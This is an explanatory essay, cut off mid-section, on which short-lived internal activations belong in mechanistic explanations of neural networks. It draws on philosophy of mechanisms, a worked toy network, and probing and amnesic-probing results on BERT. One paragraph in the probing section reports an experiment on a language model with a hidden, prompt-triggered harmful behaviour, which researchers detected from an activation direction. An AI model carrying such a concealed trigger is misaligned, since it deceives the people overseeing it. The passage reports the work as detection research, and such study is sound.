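# Which transient internal computations belong in explanations of neural network behaviour

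## What is a transient computation, and what does it mean to explain behaviour by one?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. These steps produce internal states, most of which last a fraction of a second. In a large network, these states consist of millions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, explain a network's behaviour by pointing to some of these states. A full list of the numbers would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand the network, so an explanation has to select. Short-lived states make the selection hard because some contribute to the output while others disappear without affecting it.

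On the usual account, which comes from the philosophy of science, such an explanation should describe a mechanism, an organised system of parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) applies this definition to networks. The phenomenon is the network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is typically a circuit, a subset of the network that is causally responsible for the behaviour. Their earlier paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), explains why an explanation must select which details to include. Someone could in principle write out a language model as a single mathematical function, in full detail, and still have no explanation of what the model does in a particular context.

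### Weights, activations and where a network keeps them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's value counts towards the next. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, and after training they stay fixed. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. A neuron computes its activation by adding up the values that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and applying a simple function to the sum. The network computes new activations for each input, using the same weights.

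Most of the research concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. To write a sentence, the model predicts a token, the surrounding program appends it to the text, and the model processes the longer text to predict another. A forward pass is one pass through the model's layers, from text to prediction. A run is all the processing of one input. It is a single forward pass when the behaviour being explained is one predicted token, and a long series of passes when it is a whole answer.

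A pass begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. Then come the layers, and in a standard transformer each layer has two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its result, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. To "read" from the stream is to multiply it by a matrix of weights; to "write" is to add a vector to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put the whole arrangement into one line, which leaves out only a rescaling step:

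h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer added to the stream.

The residual stream is a sum, so information that one layer adds stays there unless another layer deletes it by adding its negative, as Elhage and colleagues observe. They had reason to expect deletion because space in the stream is scarce. They estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. They saw only hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading in information and writing out its negative.

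The residual stream is not the only place where activations wait for later use. At every token position an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. The head compares the query at the current position t with the keys at all positions so far, which yields a set of proportions α, and its output is the corresponding mixture of values:

o_t = α_t1 v_1 + α_t2 v_2 + … + α_tt v_t

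*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that this formula uses only the current query but the keys and values of every earlier token. The program therefore saves keys and values in a cache instead of computing them again, and uses each query for only one step. A saved pair can contribute to the head's output at every later step, although to save memory, some systems discard the pairs they rate least important, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) points out that all tokens share the same weights, whereas the cache grows with the text.

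### Three senses of "transient"

An activation can be short-lived or changeable in several senses. Confusing these senses leads to faulty arguments about transient states, so it helps to name each one.

A state is *run-bound* if it exists only while the network processes one input. Every activation is transient in this sense, the contents of the cache included, and no weight is. Being run-bound therefore cannot disqualify a state from an explanation. The weights are the same whatever the input, so only activations can carry anything about this particular input through to the output, and an account of why the network gave this answer to this question has to mention some of them. (Some people hold that the weights are nevertheless the real components, which is a separate dispute.)

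A state is *overwritten* if one step writes it and a later step in the same run cancels or replaces it.

A state is *variable* if its value differs between inputs, or between runs on the same input. Runs on the same input can differ when the program picks each next token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. Once two runs pick different tokens, their activations differ from that token onward.

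Massive activations show that something can be transient in one of these senses but not in another. These are values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, at a few token positions, that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked them through the depth of several models and found a sharp rise, a long plateau and an abrupt fall. They count the attention and MLP parts of each layer as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 writes the extreme values. Later blocks add contributions a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the extreme values persist until block 62 roughly cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

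Massive activations are thus created and overwritten in every run, but they hardly vary. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares the affected vectors across inputs from different tasks and reports that they point in nearly the same direction each time. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced the values with their averages, and concludes that they are constants that work like bias terms, the fixed numbers a layer adds whatever its input. Sun and colleagues even describe the resulting near-constant vectors as implicit parameters of the model.

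Conversely, a cached key beyond the first layer changes from input to input, because it depends on both its token and the text before it. But nothing cancels it, and it remains available until the answer is complete unless the system discards it to save memory.

| State | Run-bound | Overwritten | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight | no | no | no |
| A massive activation | yes | yes | hardly |
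| A cached key | yes | no, unless discarded | yes |

We can't tell from any of the three columns whether the network uses the state. For massive activations, there is some evidence on both sides. Sun and colleagues argue that attention heads in existing models use the near-constant vectors to produce attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They also report that changing a model's design can suppress massive activations without making it worse at predicting text. This is only weak evidence that Llama 2 doesn't use its massive activations, because a network built differently may not need the same states.

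### One output, an ability, or a history

Whether a state belongs in an explanation also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who asks why a network did something may want to know about a single output, a general ability, or how training produced that ability. The same activation can be central to one of these answers and absent from another.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that receives "ABABA" and predicts "B". Part of the explanation lies in induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In the simplest version, a head in an early layer writes into the stream at each "B" a record that the previous token was "A". At the final "A", a head in a later layer attends to an earlier "B" with that record and raises the probability of "B" as the next token. The later head depends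 on what the earlier head wrote, which fits the finding of Elhage and colleagues that in their small models induction heads develop only when there are at least two attention layers. The record is an activation, and an explanation of this output should mention it.

How much else the explanation should include is debatable. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation that cites only induction heads does not meet that standard, because it leaves out how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict another. A stricter standard requires the explanation to include more short-lived states.

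Models can pick up a pattern from the text in front of them with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. An explanation of this ability, rather than of one output, has to cite a kind of state, such as a record of the preceding token, whose value differs from run to run. It cannot cite the specific record "an A came before", since the next text may contain no "A". The value can change as long as the state's role stays the same. But evidence for a general role is harder to get than evidence about one output. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. A researcher who finds that a state contributes to one prediction has not yet shown that it is part of the mechanism behind the ability.

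The question about training has a different kind of answer altogether. Biderman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that most mechanistic interpretability describes structures in finished models and neglects what caused them. Induction heads are one of their examples. Early work found that these heads form during training at about the time when in-context learning improves. Later work complicated the link: in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and as a model memorises a task in its weights it comes to rely less on induction heads for that task. Their other example is the selectivity of individual units, which had looked like a way of interpreting networks that perform well and turned out to be a leftover from early training. A leftover of this sort has a perfectly good explanation in the history of the network and may have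 no place in an explanation of what the network does now. (In-context learning that fades during training is transient too, in an ordinary sense of the word, but what changes there is the weights, and none of the three senses above applies.)

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers a more general taxonomy that draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. Its four axes are level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The paper applies them to research on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. Two of the axes fit the distinctions made here well. Explaining one output differs from explaining an ability in scope of generalisation. Both differ from explaining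 training in temporal scope, because a forward pass is over almost at once and training can take months.

Which states are candidates for an explanation depends largely on the timescale it covers. In an explanation of a single run, an activation that lasts for two layers is an ordinary intermediate step, like one in a long division, and its brevity is no reason to exclude it. In an explanation of training, no single activation is likely to matter, and the thing to explain is why the weights came to produce activations of that kind. Much of the unease about explaining behaviour by fleeting states may come from judging them on the wrong timescale. But choosing the right timescale is not enough to settle which states belong in the explanation, because two states in a single run can last equally long even though only one has any effect.

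### A toy network

A network small enough to follow by hand shows this. Its input x is either 1 or 0. It has three slots, a, b and c, which stand in for the residual stream and start at zero. It works in three steps:

1. Step 1 writes a = x and c = 3x.
2. Step 2 reads a and writes b = 2a.
3. Step 3 reads a and c and subtracts each from its own slot.

The output is a + b + c. For x = 1 the slots go through these values:

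| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output is 2. For x = 0 every slot stays at zero and so does the output. The network doubles its input.

Both a and c are transient in all three senses. They exist only during the run, step 3 erases them, and their values depend on x. The slot b also exists only during the run and varies with x, but it survives to the last step. Someone who inspects only the final slots will credit b with the whole output. This correctly identifies where the output is stored but explains it poorly, because b got its value from a. Adding up everything the steps wrote also misses a's role, because the contributions of a and c each cancel to zero in the sum x + 3x + 2x − x − 3x = 2x.

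Recording the slots before step 3 does not distinguish a from c either. If anything, c stands out more because it is three times as large, and it follows the input perfectly, so an observer could read x off c as reliably as off a. Millière and Buckner compare this situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think that the pond represents the word. Likewise, being able to recover x from c is no reason to think that the toy network uses c to represent x.

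Checking whether a later step reads the state doesn't distinguish a from c either, because step 3 reads both. It reads each one only to subtract exactly the number it holds, so nothing in c ever reaches the output. But step 2 has already read a and written the result into b. So a has functional relevance, meaning that the network uses it in producing the behaviour to be explained, and c doesn't, although the two appear together, vanish together and depend on the same input.

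Real networks contain the same pattern of writing and clearing. The forum post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* describes a four-layer language model in which six heads in the third layer largely remove what one head in the first layer wrote. The purpose of that first-layer head remains unclear. Nobody has a three-line program to consult for such a model, so a researcher who records its activations and finds states that appear and disappear needs a further test, such as changing one of them mid-run, to tell which were like a and which were like c.

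## What makes something part of a biological mechanism?

Biologists had to distinguish working parts from by-products long before neural network researchers did. Like the toy network, a living cell contains many things that appear and vanish while it does something, and only some of them contribute to what it does. Since about 2000, philosophers of science known as the new mechanists have tried to say what distinguishes the things that contribute and how experiments can identify them. They developed their criteria for cells and organs, but the criteria apply to the toy network with little change.

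### Entities, activities and regularity

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are things such as neurons and molecules, and activities are what those things do to produce the changes, such as binding and diffusing. For example, an explanation of how penicillin cures pneumonia is incomplete if it mentions only the penicillin and not what the penicillin does.

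One of their examples is the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The first neuron releases molecules of a neurotransmitter, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron. The binding depolarises the second neuron, meaning the voltage across its membrane becomes less negative. The release takes about a thousandth of a second, and the cells soon clear the transmitter from the gap, but the release is still accepted as part of the mechanism. The definition allows brief parts, because the organisation of a mechanism includes the order, rate and duration of its activities. If the transmitter lingered, the synapse would be worse at passing on rapid signals, since each would run into the next.

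The parts of a mechanism also don't have to be bounded objects. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, explains that the new mechanists gave up the older picture of a mechanism as a machine whose parts each have a clear location. This helps people who study neural networks, where the candidate part is often a pattern spread over thousands of numbers.

Machamer, Darden and Craver call mechanisms "regular" because a mechanism that starts from the same conditions will usually, if not invariably, run the same way again. Short-lived parts can meet this requirement. The release of transmitter, for example, is brief but recurs whenever the synapse passes on a signal. The requirement does seem to exclude a process that happens only once.

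One good reason to want regularity is that an explanation should support claims about what would have happened if something had been different. In an example from Machamer and colleagues, if one particular DNA base were different and protein synthesis operated as usual, the resulting protein would bind more tightly. This assumes that protein synthesis has a usual way of operating. But the same paper traces the regularity of a mechanism to productive continuity, meaning that each stage brings about the next without a gap, and a process that occurs only once can be continuous in that sense. It may also be a mistake to put so much weight on one word of a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the new mechanists have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, and instead describe how scientists use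 the term.

### Mechanisms that run only once

Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, defends one-off mechanisms with the death of the French critic Roland Barthes. In 1980 a laundry truck hit Barthes on a Paris street as he walked home from a lunch with François Mitterrand. Nothing about this was systematic. Barthes did not regularly lunch with Mitterrand, laundry trucks do not regularly kill critics, and a slight change in the timing would have saved him. Still, Glennan thinks that a mechanism killed Barthes, and calls it ephemeral. An ephemeral mechanism is a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

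1. Each interaction fits a reliable generalisation about how a change in one part changes another.
2. The parts may have come together by chance or through outside factors.
3. The arrangement of the parts is short-lived and unstable, and is not an instance of a type that occurs repeatedly.

Ephemeral mechanisms resemble stable ones, such as clocks and synapses, in that their parts interact reliably. Nobody could have predicted that Barthes and the truck would meet, but the truck affected him as heavy, solid vehicles ordinarily affect human bodies. This generalisation also shows that the truck's solidity and momentum matter, while the name painted on its side doesn't.

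Hochstein reports the worry that if this permissive view makes everything count as a mechanism, then calling something a mechanism explains nothing. Glennan partly avoids this problem by requiring interactions to be reliable. He describes a student who reacts to a run of misfortunes in a way that no reliable generalisation would have predicted, and concedes that the story of those misfortunes doesn't really explain what the student did.

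How ephemeral a mechanism is can also depend on how precisely we describe its result. An explanation of why a particular war broke out on a particular day in 1914 has to include the chance events around the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A stable system of alliances and armies may be enough to explain why some war broke out between the great powers. Explaining one output of a neural network differs from explaining one of its abilities in much the same way.

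So Glennan requires regularity in how the parts interact, but not in how they come together. That requirement seems right, and neural networks easily meet it. A pattern of activation may arise on one prompt and never again, but the weights that process it are fixed, so the next layer would respond in the same way if the same activations recurred. The layers also keep their arrangement from run to run, which makes a forward pass far less ephemeral than the accident in Paris.

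### The test of mutual manipulability

A mechanism usually produces more than the thing to be explained. Glennan illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A billiard player chalks the cue and strikes the cue ball, which hits the eight ball and sends it into a pocket. The same contact gives the cue ball both momentum and a blue chalk mark, but only the momentum helps to explain where the eight ball goes.

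Craver's solution, which he set out in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, is the test of mutual manipulability. As Craver, Glennan and Povich restate it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), three conditions are together enough to show that what some entity X does is relevant to what a system S does:

1. X is part of S.
2. In the conditions that the request for explanation concerns, some change to what X does changes what S does.
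3. In the same conditions, some change to what S does changes what X does.

The changes must be ideal interventions, an idea Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention changes one thing and affects a second only through the first. If φ is what X does and ψ is what S does, then setting φ to φ₁ must give ψ a value f(φ₁) that depends on φ₁, and setting ψ to ψ₁ must give φ a value g(ψ₁).

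Craver et al. use the roundworm *C. elegans* as their example. The worm backs up when something touches its head. To find out whether a neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter can remove it and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. These are bottom-up experiments because they change the part and observe the whole. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records whether the neuron fires as the worm backs up.

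Passing the test in both directions is sufficient for being a component, but Craver doesn't claim that it is necessary. He counts something as irrelevant if it fails in both directions. If it passes in only one, as sterile effects and background conditions do, the test alone isn't enough to decide, even though these are two common kinds of non-component.

A sterile effect is something that the process causes but that does not contribute to the behaviour being explained. The sounds of heart valves closing are a familiar example. When the heart beats faster, the sounds come faster, so they pass the top-down test. But they fail the bottom-up test, because the heart would pump as much blood as before if someone cancelled the sounds with opposite vibrations. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reason in the same way about barometers, whose mercury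 falls before a storm, though the storm would come even if someone had destroyed every barometer.

If a drug blocks one neuron's release of transmitter, the next neuron receives no signal, so the release is part of the signalling mechanism. A heart sound plays no such role in pumping blood. Both are over in a fraction of a second, but the heart sound lasts longer, so a rule against short-lived parts would exclude either both of them or only the transmitter release.

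Whether an effect is sterile depends on the behaviour to be explained. Craver and colleagues insist that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for particular things it does. They compare a mechanism without activities to a stopped clock, whose parts we can identify only by imagining it running. Heart sounds contribute nothing to blood circulation, but they are an essential part of the process by which a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve.

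A background condition is something that the behaviour needs but that does not change with it. If the worm's dish gets cold enough, the worm stops backing up, but tapping the worm doesn't change the dish's temperature. However, some components also fit this description. Craver and colleagues discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame in which the spindle between the pedals turns. Without the bracket, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by manipulating the bracket.

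| | Does changing it change the behaviour? | Does setting off the behaviour change it? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of transmitter | yes | yes | component |
| Heart sound | no | yes | sterile effect |
| Temperature of the dish | yes | no | background condition |
| Bottom bracket | yes | no | component |

Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component because it takes part in the turning of the spindle, which comes between the push on the pedals and the motion of the bicycle. But the temperature of the dish also affects events between the tap and the worm's reversal, so the difference between a passive component and a background condition is probably one of degree.

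Sterile effects are easier to exclude, but this requires a further principle. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, find in Craver's book the principle that a part is not a component if it makes no difference to the behaviour of the whole under any circumstances. Taken literally, "under any circumstances" is too demanding, because a violent enough vibration would presumably disturb the heart that made it. Like the test itself, the principle needs to be limited to the conditions under which we want to explain the behaviour.

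### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The most serious objection to mutual manipulability is that nobody could ever carry out the top-down half of the test. Baumgartner and Gebharter explain why with the *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. In a bottom-up experiment, an experimenter can block the release of the ions with a drug and see whether the leaves still fold. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter would touch the plant and measure the ions. To be an ideal intervention on the folding, the touch would have to affect the ions only by way of the folding. But the folding consists of what the ions, the pressure and the tissue do, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of them. The touch is therefore a common cause of the folding and of the events that make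 it up.

The argument applies to every whole and every part. Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver's conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, and conclude that no mechanism has any components.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, arrives at the same difficulty by way of causation. Craver and colleagues set out the argument in four claims:

- What X does is part of what S does.
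- The test requires an intervention on what S does with respect to what X does.
- If intervening on one thing changes another, the first is a cause of the second.
- Wholes and their parts do not cause each other.

The last claim is hard to give up, because saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half. But anyone who accepts all four claims has to say that the worm's reversal both causes and does not cause the firing of a neuron that is part of it. The philosopher Bert Leuridan rejects the last claim and treats the relation between a mechanism and its components as causation in both directions. Most mechanists do not accept this. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead treat the obstacle as evidence. They argue that if a part and a whole pass the test under a relaxed definition of intervention, and every attempt to change the whole also changes some of its parts, the best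 explanation is that the whole consists of those parts.

Craver and colleagues reply that the conditions were only ever meant to be sufficient, so it doesn't follow that mechanisms have no components. This softens the conclusion but leaves the problem, since a sufficient condition that nothing can meet is useless. Their main reply is that top-down experiments never intervened on a whole in the first place. Building on Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018), among other work, they describe a mechanism as a process with an input and an output:

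input → … → what X does → … → output

In the case of the worm, the tap on the head is the input and the backward movement is the output. The behaviour as a whole is everything that leads from one to the other. An experimenter who taps the head and records the neuron is changing the input and measuring a later event, and there is nothing incoherent about that. Craver and colleagues then restate the test as four requirements, which they call matched interlevel experiments:

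- If the experimenter sets off the input but prevents what X does, the output changes or fails to occur.
- If the experimenter stimulates X, the output occurs.
- If the experimenter sets off the input and the output occurs, X's activity occurs too.
- The activity in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the top-down experiment, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

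The matching requirement is new. Suppose a tap on the worm's head makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. The neuron is active in both cases, but the activities are different. Activities can also differ in strength. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster but cannot kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can.

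Blood flow in the brain increases while someone performs a mental task, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, this correlation alone does not make blood flow an explanation of the performance. Without the matching requirement, blood flow might seem to pass in both directions, because the task increases it and cutting it off would stop the performance. However, the task raises the flow a little, whereas cutting off the blood removes it entirely. To meet the requirement, an experiment would have to change the flow by about as much as the task does.

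Craver and colleagues conclude that an activity that meets all four requirements lies causally between the input and the output. They propose that this causal betweenness is what makes something a component, and that the experiments are only evidence for it. Something can be a component even when that evidence is missing. For example, a person who loses one kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood with the other, so removing a kidney may make no measurable difference, even though both kidneys regulated it before. A component also doesn't have to make the output more likely. If a shot at goal goes in off the referee's head, the deflection probably made a goal less likely, but it still lies on the path from the kick to the goal.

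Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the reply turns explanation by components into a kind of causal explanation, whereas Craver had set out to describe a relation different from causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise argues that the new account avoids incoherence only by reducing components to causal intermediaries. Losing this distinction is acceptable when sorting activations, because whether a state contributed to an output is already a causal question.

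Another of Baumgartner and Casini's complaints matters more for networks: the new test can't establish that something is *not* a component. An activity that fails the test may be a sterile effect, or it may have a backup, as each kidney does. Causal betweenness does exclude sterile effects, because something that has no influence on the output can't lie on a path to it. In practice, though, a failed experiment can't show that there is no such path unless the experimenter can also rule out a backup.

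### Applying the test to the toy network

The toy network writes a = x and c = 3x, then b = 2a, then erases a and c and outputs the sum of the slots. Both a and c respond to the input, so both pass top-down. For the bottom-up experiments, we change one slot immediately after step 1 and let the rest of the run proceed:

| Input x | Change after step 1 | Normal output | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
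| 1 | set a to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | set a to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | set c to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | set c to 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the value in a eliminates the output, and inserting it without the input produces the output. The values also match those in ordinary runs, where a is 0 or 1. So a lies between the input and the output and is a component of the mechanism that doubles x. Changing c, even to 1,000, would make no difference to the output, because step 3 subtracts whatever value c holds. There is also no backup that could compensate for the change, since the three steps are the whole network and none of them passes on anything from c. This makes c a sterile effect, like the chalk mark on the cue ball.

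The time of the intervention matters, because changing a after step 2 does not affect the output. By then b already holds its value, and step 3 is about to erase a. This case shows why it is better to treat betweenness as a relation between events, as Craver and colleagues do, than as a relation between places. The component is a's holding the value 1 when step 2 reads it, and a's still holding 1 a moment later contributes nothing to the output.

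If x is 1 and we stop step 3 from erasing c, the output is 5 instead of 2, even though c's value makes no difference when the erasure works. Similarly, the body removes many by-products that contribute nothing and would do harm if they stayed. But if we set c to 0 after step 1, there is nothing to erase and the output is still 2. An explanation of how the network doubles its input can therefore leave out both c and its erasure, though the erasure is needed to explain why c doesn't spoil the result.

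## How do researchers test whether an internal state affects the output?

To find out what an internal state does, researchers now usually change it during a run and compare the result with an ordinary run. Someone who checked only what each slot of the toy network contains would rate c as highly as a, although c contributes nothing to the output. Much of the research on language models in the late 2010s relied on such checks.

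### Reading information from a state

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a layer contains information about parts of speech, for example, they run many sentences through the network, record the layer's activation vector h for each word, and train the probe on these vectors and their correct labels without changing the network. A linear probe learns weights W and a constant vector k, and computes Wh + k to score each possible label. If the probe correctly labels words it wasn't trained on, h contains information about parts of speech.

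Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise with mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the internal state, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A probe's expected cross-entropy error is never smaller than H(Z | h), so h must contain at least H(Z) minus that error in information about Z. A small error is therefore evidence that h contains information about Z, but a large error shows very little, because a better probe might succeed.

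A complex enough probe may also succeed by computing the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a control by Hewitt and Liang, who train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the difference is small, the first probe's success provides little evidence about the network.

This control doesn't address the main problem, which is that the network may never use what the probe finds, as with c.

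A warning system only needs a reliable sign of a behaviour, so it can monitor an internal state without anyone knowing whether that state affects the output. Barez and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour triggered by the prompt. The experimenters took pairs of short dialogues in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and computed the average difference between the activations. When they scored new inputs along this direction, a triggered input ranked above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Someone who wants to explain the behaviour also has to find out whether the network relies on the state.

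### Harding's three criteria

Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say what else a state needs if it is to represent something. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task in question.
3. *Misrepresentation*: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

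She treats these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. In the toy network, c meets the first criterion but not the second. The slot a meets all three. It meets the third because setting it to 1 when x is 0 makes the later steps run as if the input were 1, so the output is 2.

The third criterion is meant to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if a state can indicate "verb" when the word is a noun.

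*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. The criterion would also conflict with the first one if representing were the same as carrying information in the sense used by the philosopher Fred Dretske. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, he held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, and on that definition no state could misrepresent. Harding's version avoids the conflict because the information belongs to the whole pattern across many inputs, so a single vector can still be mistaken. For example, a state that generally tracks parts of speech well can be wrong about "waltzes".

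*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. This is hardly a drawback when explaining behaviour, because a component always belongs to the mechanism for some particular behaviour.

The most important criterion for including a state in an explanation is whether the network uses it. Harding proposes to test this by reducing the information that the state carries about a property, leaving the state otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the network performs worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows in what form the later layers read it, so she requires the intervention to make every successful and plausible probe less certain. It is also hard to leave the rest of the state unchanged, because one vector carries information about many properties.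 For example, to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT may rely both on which nouns are singular and on the grammatical structure that links one of them to the verb. An attempt to remove the information about which nouns are singular might also damage the information about structure, and then a wrong answer wouldn't show which of them BERT had used.

### Amnesic probing

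Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran a test of this kind on BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and deleted the directions in activation space that the probe relied on. For a single direction w, the deletion is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors on and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting directions can make predictions worse whatever information those directions contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

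These results are for vectors from BERT's last layer when the model could see all the words. Without any deletion, it predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
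| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from deletion (p = 0.871), although six properties are too few to say much about the general relationship.

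Some of the positive results are weaker than they look. Deleting grammatical relations did the most damage, but it also removed most of the vector, and deleting as many random directions did nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target words hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67% with both kinds of deletion. By their own rule, this gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations at that point. The result for the 12 parts of speech is more convincing, since targeted deletion lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points and random deletion lowered it by about 4.

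Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties at earlier layers. With the target words hidden, probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network, but deleting it harmed BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. How easily a probe can read a property at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the property affects the output from there. Phrase boundaries seemed irrelevant at the last layer but made some difference in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that BERT may process them early and no longer use them by the end.

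The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and probes occasionally did better in the layers after a deletion. Barez and colleagues add that the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to produce the answer. The network may therefore have used the property even if deleting it leaves the output undamaged. Their 2026 survey lists "the model uses *P*" among the conclusions that probing alone can't support, and recommends probes mainly for choosing what to test by intervention.

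Experimenters can also reverse a piece of information instead of deleting it, which bears on Harding's third criterion. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's vector for a hidden verb so that it wrongly indicated that the verb was inside, or outside, a relative clause. They then measured how often BERT chose a singular verb where it needed a plural one, or the reverse. A change in errors in the direction that grammar predicts is better evidence that BERT uses the information than a general decline in accuracy, which could also result from damage to the vector.

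### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Many experiments replace a whole state instead of one property of it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of changing a state z from its normal value z₁ to another value z₂ as

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

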